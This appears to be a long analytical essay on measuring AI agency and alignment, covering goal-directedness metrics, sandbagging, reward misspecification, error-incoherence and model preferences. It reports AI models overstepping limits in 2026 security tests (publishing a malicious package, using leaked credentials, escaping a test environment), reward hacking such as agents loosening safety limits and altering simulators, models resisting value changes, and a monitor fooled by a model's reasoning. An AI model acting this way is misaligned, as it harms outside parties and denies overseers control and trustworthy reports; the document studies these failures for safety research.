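Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argues that a slightly misaligned AI could be worse than a badly misaligned one, contrary to what the tolerant view assumes. An AI that cares about nothing human might fill the future with factories and no one to suffer in them. A slightly misaligned AI might care about creating living minds, as many people do, but be wrong about what makes their lives good.

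A toy calculation shows how this could affect decisions about safety work. Suppose an empty future is worth 0, a future full of good lives is worth 100, and a near miss, a future full of mildly bad lives, is worth −50. Suppose also that the empty future is certain without alignment research. If research creates a 10% chance of the near miss and a 2% chance of the good future, the expected value falls from 0 to −3, even though the AI's values have become closer to human ones on average. If further research raises the chance of the near miss to 20% and of the good future to 60%, the expected value rises to 50. With these numbers, research raises the expected value above 0 only if it makes the good future more than half as likely as the near miss.

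The conclusion depends heavily on the numbers, and nobody has good estimates of them. An AI with no interest in minds might still create suffering ones for its own purposes, such as experiments, which would make the wide miss worse. People who think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness would value the near miss far below −50 and demand better odds.

Tomasik's case doesn't conflict with the 2ε limit. An AI that prefers miserable lives to an empty world is badly wrong about some states, even if it has most of the components of human values. It is close to human values only if closeness is measured by the number of components it gets right. If closeness is instead measured by the largest gap between its values and human ones across all states, reducing that gap lowers the most that people can lose.

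## Whether agency can be measured apart from ability and alignment

In the railway example, optimizing power was a number that anyone could raise without changing the agent's values, but real systems have no such number. Scoring alignment and agency separately requires a measure of agency that doesn't change just because a system becomes more skilled or better behaved. The most developed attempts measure goal-directedness, which is only one part of agency, since a system can pursue a goal fully and still have little autonomy or generality.

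### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Under Dennett's test, a system has goals if assuming that it does helps predict its behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this test into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

An observer first chooses a set of decisions and a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. The observer then works out how a system pursuing that utility function would behave at every level of success. At each level, the predicted behaviour is otherwise as random as possible (the "maximum entropy" part), so the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level. MEG is the advantage of the best of these predictions over a uniform guess:

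MEG = average of [log *P*(action, under the best prediction) − log(1 / number of possible actions)], summed over all decisions.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives 80% to the cheese's side, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is −0.50. Predicting 50% for each side gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

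A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the same goal with its sign reversed predicts its moves perfectly. MEG therefore doesn't depend on whether a system's goal is good, which is necessary for measuring agency separately from alignment.

MEG does less well at leaving out ability. Suppose a mouse always follows its nose, but its nose is right only 80% of the time. The mouse scores 0.19 if the observer models it as responding to the cheese's position. It scores 0.69 if the observer models it as responding to the smell, because it always makes the best move given what it smells. MEG can therefore discount the nose's accuracy only if the observer knows how accurate it is.

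The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions. Ten choices like the mouse's allow a score of up to 6.9, so raw scores from short and long tasks aren't comparable. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that behaviour is goal-directed rather than random, and a longer task can provide more of it.

If the observer doesn't know the goal, MEG is the highest score that any utility function in some chosen class achieves. The observer can also choose target variables and consider every utility function over them. For example, someone who suspects that a content recommender influences its users' preferences, but doesn't know in which direction, could choose those preferences as the target. In complicated cases a neural network can represent the utility function, but the search may miss the best one, so the result is only a lower bound on MEG.

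MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares where an agent has to reach a goal while wind pushes it toward a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, both scores fell toward zero. They then enlarged the goal area, using an agent that behaved perfectly. The known-goal score fell because many ways of behaving now succeeded, which made success weaker evidence of trying. The unknown-goal score stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted its moves better than the agent's real one did.

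### Comparing a model with its own ability

A clumsy system and a half-hearted one can get the same MEG score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance).

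Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 18 cm, and the model builds a 16.5 cm tower. Its score is 0.5, because its tower beats the random average by 1.5 cm out of a possible 3 cm. A less able model that could build to 16 cm at most would score 1 if it reached that height, even though its tower would be shorter.

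The difficult part is estimating the 18 cm. Everitt and colleagues use tasks that divide into subtasks and test the model on each subtask alone. For the tower, they ask the model to estimate the height of a single block from noisy measurements, which it can repeat any number of times, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.

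The four main tasks each used three to five blocks. The first was the tower task. In the second, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the third, it also had to build those towers, using commands that sometimes misfired, with random Wikipedia passages added as distractions. The fourth combined all of these, including measuring the blocks. In March and April 2025, the researchers ran three Gemini models, three GPT models and two Claude models, 30 times per setting.

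Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring. All eight took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

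The goal-directedness scores also differed from task performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to instructions, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they got lower scores for goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was similar in a further test, in which a tower of 15 blocks kept falling down and the model could either rebuild it or give up.

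Everitt and colleagues tested whether prompts could change goal-directedness by telling Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The first prompt improved its towers and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. But even with the first prompt, the model performed well below its estimated full ability, which is a little surprising because it was one of the two models closest to a full score.

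The estimate of full ability assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If the model in the example also measured carelessly when tested on single blocks, the estimate might be 17 cm instead of 18, and its score would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If it were equally careless on the single blocks and the full task, it would score 1. *GDM paper*, a reader's comment on the work, suggests using the measure to detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The measure could catch a model that holds back only on the large task, but a model that held back on every task would look fully goal-directed.

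### Measurements on newer models

According to the same comment, the test is mostly saturated, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scoring above 95%. The test therefore can't be used to tell whether later models are more goal-directed, and no one seems to have published a rerun with harder tasks on 2026 models.

The broadest recent evidence measures behavioural traits instead. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 27,803 records of 80 models at work, including several models from 2026. They used a language model to label what the agent did at each step, removed the average effects of the task and of the software running the agent, and looked for traits that stayed stable within a model and differed between models. One such trait was planfulness, which was highest in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 and lowest in GPT-5.1.

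Newer models were more planful, which fits the impression that agency is increasing. But planfulness also correlated with success at the tasks, and Zhao and colleagues didn't adjust it for ability. A model may plan more because it pursues its goals more fully or because it is better at planning. Questionnaires wouldn't settle this, because the traits the models reported in them had little to do with how they behaved.

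### What a low score can mean

Everitt and colleagues score a model only on the goal in the prompt. They acknowledge that it may also have goals from its training, such as keeping its answers short or finishing quickly, which could conflict with careful measuring. A score of 0.5 could then come from a weak agent or from a strong agent with a slightly different goal.

Suppose that the model could have built the 18 cm tower with 20 measurements but took only four and built a 16.5 cm tower. If it values height but subtracts 0.1 cm for each measurement, it values the taller tower at 16.0 and the shorter one at 16.1, so stopping early was the better choice by its own standard. Its agency is high, and the shortfall in height is a small misalignment. A separate agency score should reveal this combination.

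There are other explanations for the same tower, and further experiments might tell them apart:

| Why the tower is only 16.5 cm | Pursuit of any goal | A possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model loses track of the task | Weak | Reminders partway through help a lot |
| It measures every block once out of habit | Weak | It does so even when two blocks are nearly tied |
| It wants a tall tower but also few steps | Strong | It spends extra measurements on near ties only |
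| It wants the tower to be mediocre | Strong | It avoids the best blocks even when it knows their heights |

An unknown-goal measure such as MEG could help, but only if the observer chooses the right target variables. If these included both the height of the tower and the number of measurements, the economical model would score highly, but the observer would have to think of counting measurements. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG can be misleadingly low if a system pursues something nobody included. Including everything fails too, because if a system's own actions are among the targets, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for appearing to pursue those actions as its goal. For this reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would be uninformative.

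A more general obstacle is that any goal fits any behaviour if the agent's planning can be irrational in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* for an agent divided into a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into behaviour. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't necessarily help.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of behavior doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest explanations are degenerate, such as an agent that wants nothing and just happens to act as it does. And for any sensible explanation, there is another of about the same complexity with the opposite goal and a planner that always picks what is worst for that goal. The model that built a 16.5 cm tower might want a tall tower, or it might want a short one and be very bad at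 building it.

MEG avoids this result by assuming a planner whose mistakes are random and become rarer the more they set back its goal. This assumption is reasonable for a distracted mouse but less so for a model that makes the same minor mistake in every run. Unknown-goal measures therefore only partly solve the problem. A high score can show that a system pursues some goal strongly, if the observer has included the right variables and the assumption about mistakes roughly holds, but a low score remains ambiguous.

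Knowing a system's goal isn't always enough to predict what it will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work in its usual patients. It then gets patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two beliefs about how the disease works fit all the observations but favour opposite treatments for these patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the AI's preference for the second treatment over the first could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. In other cases, the observations do rule out some actions, which could be enough if those are the dangerous ones.

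### Looking inside the model

If behaviour is ambiguous, a researcher can look inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes, each given to it in full as text. They trained a classifier to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, the positions the model encoded for itself and the goal.

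On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, so many mistakes look like confusion about the maze rather than a lack of effort to reach the goal. Everitt and colleagues' subtasks are meant to separate ability from effort using the agent's behavior, and this method does something similar using its internals.

The 57.9% probably makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. With only four possible moves, some wrong moves would match the reconstructed maze by chance. The model's moves also fit the real maze better overall than the reconstructed one, and changing its internal activity in a single layer didn't reliably change what it did.

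Arghal and colleagues also found a hint of a second goal. When they put a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. They suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A score based only on reaching the exit would count these detours as weak pursuit of the goal, even though the model may have been pursuing the key in some of them.

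### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

The difficulties so far have been about finding out how goal-directed a system is, but *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that this question has no objective answer. On this view, a measurement describes how well a system fits the observer's model of it, not a property of the system itself.

Their main argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, any food, or just to have the cheese now and eat it later. One can always add another condition to the goal, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit every version. The goal of finding cheese also doesn't have to be inside the mouse. The mouse might search only for something yellow and find cheese because the yellow things around it are cheese.

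Agency is harder to measure when several agents interact. If two mice compete for the same cheese, one might move away from it as a bluff. To tell a bluff from a bad sense of smell, an observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. This is a serious practical limit on measuring agency in AI agents that work with people and with each other, but agency can still be a real quantity even if it is hard to calculate.

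Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that examining a system's internals helps, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. They criticise Xu and Rivera (2024), who in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* trained a classifier to recognise, from a language model's internal activity, whether its training had rewarded a few tokens or all of them. Xu and Rivera treat rewarding only a few tokens as a stand-in for goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier that read the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying each network's task.

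That experiment is weak evidence that models don't encode goals, because the classifier read fixed weights, and a goal might be easier to find in what a network does as it runs. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found one there. They gave a coding model a list of steps to program and studied its attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. They identified 122 heads whose output carried the next step. Three tokens before the model began to write the code for a step, they could obtain a correct description of the step from these heads over 90% of the time. When they inserted the same output while the model was writing a program in another language, it usually carried out the same step with different code.

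This partly answers the objection about different implementations, since one internal state led to the same operation by different routes. But the steps were in the prompt, and the model seems to keep rereading them instead of maintaining the goal as it works. The result is good evidence that a model can represent an assigned goal, but weaker evidence about goals that nobody assigned.

The best reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is that the observer does have to make choices, but two observers who make the same choices should get the same result. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, which includes where the system ends and its environment begins, and what counts as a meaningful goal. Without a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20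 degrees has that temperature as its goal. Speed also depends on a reference frame, but a speedometer can still be wrong. Similarly, MEG has a definite value once an observer has fixed the decisions, the targets and the environment.

Some frames are also better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing between them by how well they predict or explain behaviour. If one description of an agent keeps predicting what it does in new tests and another fails, that difference in predictive success comes from the agent. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further, concluding from Dennett's criterion that if it is useful to describe a system as an agent, that is at least good evidence that it is one. Rajcic and Søgaard would accept part of this, since they don't object to using such measures as practical tools if the assumptions are stated.

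The reply works better for measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal than for identifying the goal. Two goals that predict the same actions give the same MEG score, so an observer can measure the mouse's goal-directedness without deciding whether it wants cheese or food. For alignment, which goal the system has can matter most. An agent that wants a safe chemical plant and one that wants convincing footage of a safe plant would get the same agency score as long as neither could fake the footage.

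## How failures change as models become more capable

An agent that wants convincing footage of a safe chemical plant will fake the footage in every run once it is able to. Another agent might want the plant to be safe and still damage it, by misreading a gauge in one run and forgetting an alarm in the next. Running an agent several times and comparing the results would catch many of these mistakes, but it would not expose the faked footage, because the runs would all agree. The choice of safeguards therefore depends on which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve.

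### Flawed rewards and abler agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately set up failures of the first kind. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agents acted in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents of different sizes on each, and scored the agents by the true reward. The largest agents had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

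In one traffic simulation, the true aim was a short average commute, but the agent earned reward for high average speed. Small agents let their cars merge onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp. Highway traffic then flowed freely, which raised the average speed but left the people in the stopped cars stranded. The switch came suddenly at a certain size, so extrapolating from the small agents would not have predicted it. Pan and colleagues call such a switch a phase transition.

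With five of the nine flawed rewards, true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. The other four rewards did not cause this decline. For example, Riverraid agents rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible also scored more points as they improved, because surviving took them past checkpoints. This fits the fragility theorems, which show that a small flaw can be disastrous without showing that it usually is.

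Two of the five failures are debatable, while the three traffic failures are more clear-cut. The larger insulin agents reduced the patient's health risk but cost more, and they count as misaligned only because the true reward measured the cost to a patient with little money. The larger pandemic agents kept both hospital use and restrictions low by acting early, but the true reward penalized early action as politically damaging. Many people would prefer the larger agent in both cases.

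Pan and colleagues also found that the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, so failures were hard to predict from ordinary behaviour. They tried to detect bad agents by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied the same problem in language models. Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating *n* answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest.

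The true score first rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, these formulas fit the results well:

- Best of *n* answers: true score = *d* · (α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: true score = *d* · (α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Keeping the best of six answers then raises the true score by about 0.8, and keeping the best of about 1,400 raises it by 1.25, the maximum. Choosing from more answers than that lowers the true score, and with about 200 billion answers the whole gain would be gone. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

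Larger proxies and more training data gave better true scores. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion: the true score peaked at about the same *d*, with a similar gap between proxy and true scores. This seems to conflict with the traffic result, where larger agents did worse. One possible explanation is that the larger traffic agents found a strategy that the smaller ones had missed, while both language models were mostly choosing among similar answers. Gao and colleagues compared only two language model sizes and warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

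Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, and that smaller models rely more on simple features such as answer length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

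### Splitting error into bias and variance

Those experiments all began with a flawed measure of success, so they could hardly show how often capable models fail for other reasons. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined tasks where they thought the training target was roughly right. They ran the same model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

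error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error across all tasks that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its results vary but are correct on average.

Total error can fall while error-incoherence rises. Suppose that two models each estimate the weight of a 100 kg shipment four times.

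| | Estimates (kg) | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller model** | 88, 90, 90, 92 | 90 | 100 | 2 | 102 | 2% |
| **Larger model** | 96, 98, 100, 102 | 99 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 83% |

The larger model is much more accurate, and most of its remaining error is variation between its estimates. Averaging its four estimates removes most of that error, but averaging the smaller model's estimates hardly helps.

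Hägele and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, a coding test in which agents fix bugs in real software, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, usually running each question at least 30 times. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split based on KL divergence, and two other versions gave similar results.

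Most clearly, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or its sequence of actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers split the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had higher error-incoherence, though accuracy was about the same in both. Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

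Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

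They also report a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem less coherent to the second. This is weaker evidence, since people may call Google incoherent only because it does many things.

Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. Averaging helps with a quiz, but an agent that has deleted a database usually can't go back and average several attempts. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

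### What test errors can reveal about goals

The main objection to that conclusion is that a wrong answer to a chemistry question usually reflects a gap in the model's knowledge rather than its goals. A weak model that always chooses option C has a large bias but no meaningful goal. A larger model may have less bias simply because it knows more chemistry. The disconnection questions are more relevant to a model's goals, but they test what models say about themselves.

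Critics also object that error-incoherence measures what share of a model's error is random, not how large the error is. A model whose errors were tiny and almost entirely random would have very high error-incoherence, and it could still be extremely good at pursuing a goal that people dislike. Defenders reply that the measure is meant to describe what failures look like when they happen, and that a consistent wrong goal would appear as bias. It would if the model pursued the goal during the test, but if the model behaved well until it had a chance to pursue the goal, the goal would add nothing to its measured bias.

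The finding about longer reasoning may have another explanation. On some questions, a short argument can support only one or two answers, while a long one can make several look plausible. The answers from long runs would then vary more because of the question, even when the longer half of the runs is compared with the shorter half.

A further problem is that rare failures have high error-incoherence whatever their cause. Suppose that a run on some task goes wrong with probability *p* and otherwise goes right. Scoring these outcomes as 1 and 0 gives an average of *p*, so bias² is *p*² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The total error is *p*, and error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. An agent that erases a database in one run out of 50 therefore has an error-incoherence of 98%, whether it slipped or has a fixed wrong goal that it can act on only when an administrator happens to leave a password in a file.

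By contrast, an agent that always fails on two tasks out of 100 and never on the others has the same failure rate but an error-incoherence of 0. So the measure distinguishes predictable failures from unpredictable ones, which is useful for designing safeguards, but it doesn't distinguish failures caused by wrong goals from slips. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the narrower term "error-incoherence", which is an improvement on "incoherence", the word used in the conference abstract.

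Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that part of a model's bias can come from a gap between the training objective and what people intended. They believe this gap was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that it would dominate when the objective is poor, because greater capability shrinks the other sources of error. Pan and colleagues gave their models poor objectives, so the two sets of results are compatible. A capable model may fail mostly at random if its objective is good, but more and more consistently if its objective is bad.

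### Preferences that become more coherent with scale

A more direct way to look for goals is to ask models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders to estimate how often a model would choose each outcome.

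They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. The researchers also gave each outcome *x* a utility with mean μₓ and variance σₓ², and predicted the chance of choosing *x* over *y* as

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. These predictions became more accurate as models grew, so a single noisy ranking described larger models better. When a question called for a free choice, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

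The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values, but also more averse to gaining power by coercion.

None of this contradicts the finding that larger models' errors on hard tasks can vary more. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's choices between outcomes are consistent with each other, and Hägele and colleagues measured whether its errors repeat. A model can rank outcomes consistently and still make different errors each time it attempts a hard task.

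Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) dispute that a model's preferences follow a single ranking in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. If a model follows one ranking with random noise, and it prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, it should prefer A to C at least 70% of the time. Seven open models violated this rule more than noise could explain on nearly every task. In one moral dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

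A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better, as if the model picked one ranking at random each time it answered. Predicting the choices in moral dilemmas took one ranking for Gemma 4 31B and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But it also took nearly five to predict how OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of American cities, and differences in values can't explain that. Extra rankings may therefore reflect different kinds of error as well as different values. The models were also fairly small, so the result doesn't rule out greater coherence in larger ones.

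Even a coherent ranking may not guide what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that fitted rankings predicted seven newer models' choices, with 94.4% accuracy on held-out pairs. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a given outcome if the entry won. Judges who didn't know the promised outcome compared entries written for outcomes the model ranked high with entries written for outcomes it ranked low.

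The entries for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written with an instruction stressing how important it was to perform well won 76.8% of comparisons with entries for the same task without it, so the models could have done better work. The rankings may be only answers to questionnaires. Alternatively, the models may try about equally hard for any acceptable cause, as a professional translator might. Zhou and Ackerman give the second explanation some support, since they found that entries for harmful causes won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor.

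*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites other work in which models' behaviour often differed from their stated values and their actual choices were only moderately coherent. Stated preferences become more coherent in larger models, which is good evidence that these models represent outcomes in a more orderly way, but weaker evidence that they have goals they would act on.

### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

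Real failures of capable agents avoid some of these problems because they happened during long tasks with real consequences. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

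In the Claude tests, the model had to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Anthropic later identified a fourth incident, and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. In its September assessment, the company withdrew that explanation as too generous and instead identified two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish the task.

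In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. One of those machines leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. The model wrote repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. But when Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

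Anthropic then replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. This suggests that a mistaken belief was not the whole cause of the behaviour.

Yet the model gave some weight to real harm. When an added line told it explicitly that it was dealing with a live host on the public internet, it never continued the original attack, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely also involved both false beliefs and too little care.

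| Model | What it took the target to be | What happened when the evidence changed | What the failure most resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5** | Part of a simulation | Hints changed its statements but not its actions; a plain statement stopped the original attack | Recklessness, with biased reasoning to support it |
| **Internal research model** | Part of a replica of the whole internet | It stopped when it realized its mistake, but most replays continued the attack | A mistaken belief that it held on to too long |
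| **Claude Opus 4.7** | A real company that it was allowed to attack | It attacked much less often in replays with signs that nobody had authorized this | A mistaken belief that it barely checked |

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to avoid oversight, so in that sense the incidents don't look like wrong goals. But a model that pursues its task and gives too little weight to people outside the task has the wrong priorities, much like a proxy that leaves out something people care about. This counts as a wrong goal if avoiding harm is part of the goal, but not if it is a limit on how to pursue the goal.

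The incidents also look more like persistent effort than a hot mess. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, most of them to get its package published. Hägele and colleagues' measure compares separate runs, so it can miss persistence within one run. In Anthropic's simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Under the formula for yes-or-no failures, error-incoherence on this task would be about 20% for Mythos 5 and 70% for the newer models, even if all three acted for the same reason.

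Another experiment suggests that the model's priorities were unstable. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A model that consistently respected or disregarded limits would have responded the same way in both cases. Mythos 5's own recent actions seem to have made it more likely to keep going.

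Recklessness of this kind doesn't simply increase with capability. The internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5 and behaved better, and biased reasoning has generally declined across Anthropic's released models. The company thinks changes in training are probably responsible, though it found no single cause. It also warns against relying too much on the 30% figure, because the newer models did harm only after saying that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test.

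There were four incidents in 481 million transcripts, but very few of those transcripts gave a model the opportunity to cause one. The rate depends on the situations in the sample, as does Mythos Preview's low rate of destructive actions. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Suppose such a situation arises once in a million runs and a model does serious harm in 80% of such cases. A test of 100,000 ordinary runs would miss the problem about 92% of the time, while ten runs of the right situation would almost certainly reveal it.

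This kind of failure can happen without a setup error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online.

More capable models may also be harder to monitor when they fail. Anthropic checked whether new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the worst one, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour.

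## Whether limiting agency can make up for imperfect alignment

Blocking a model's actions limits the harm its priorities can cause but doesn't improve those priorities. If harm depends on both alignment and agency, developers might be able to accept less exact alignment if they build weaker agents. Marklund and colleagues examine this tradeoff in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*.

### Why random behaviour can be safe

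Marklund and colleagues model a designer who has a true reward in mind and an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximizes a proxy for that reward. Both the reward and the proxy depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. They compare this agent with two ignorant ones.

An agent with an uninformed policy knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The baseline is the highest expected reward that such a policy can get, and it roughly represents the world before anyone deploys an AI. A second agent knows the environment perfectly but maximizes an objective unrelated to the designer's. If it were a superintelligent robot, it might rearrange the world to fit an arbitrary pattern, so its expected reward is near zero.

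A catastrophe is an expected reward below some safety threshold between these two levels. This definition is milder than Cross and colleagues', in which human value falls to the lowest possible level.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If the agent acted at random, it would struggle to get even one change accepted. A very capable agent that used the number of outages as its proxy might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that tests its code. Outages would become less frequent until a catastrophic blackout occurred.

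The safety of random behaviour is an assumption about the environment, not something the theorems prove. The assumption is reasonable where engineers review every change, but much less so where a system directly controls dangerous equipment, as MCAS did when it followed simple rules and still caused two crashes.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues prove that if a fully capable agent's expected reward reaches the safety threshold, its proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

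information ≥ (1/*p*) · *D*(*V*, *b*)

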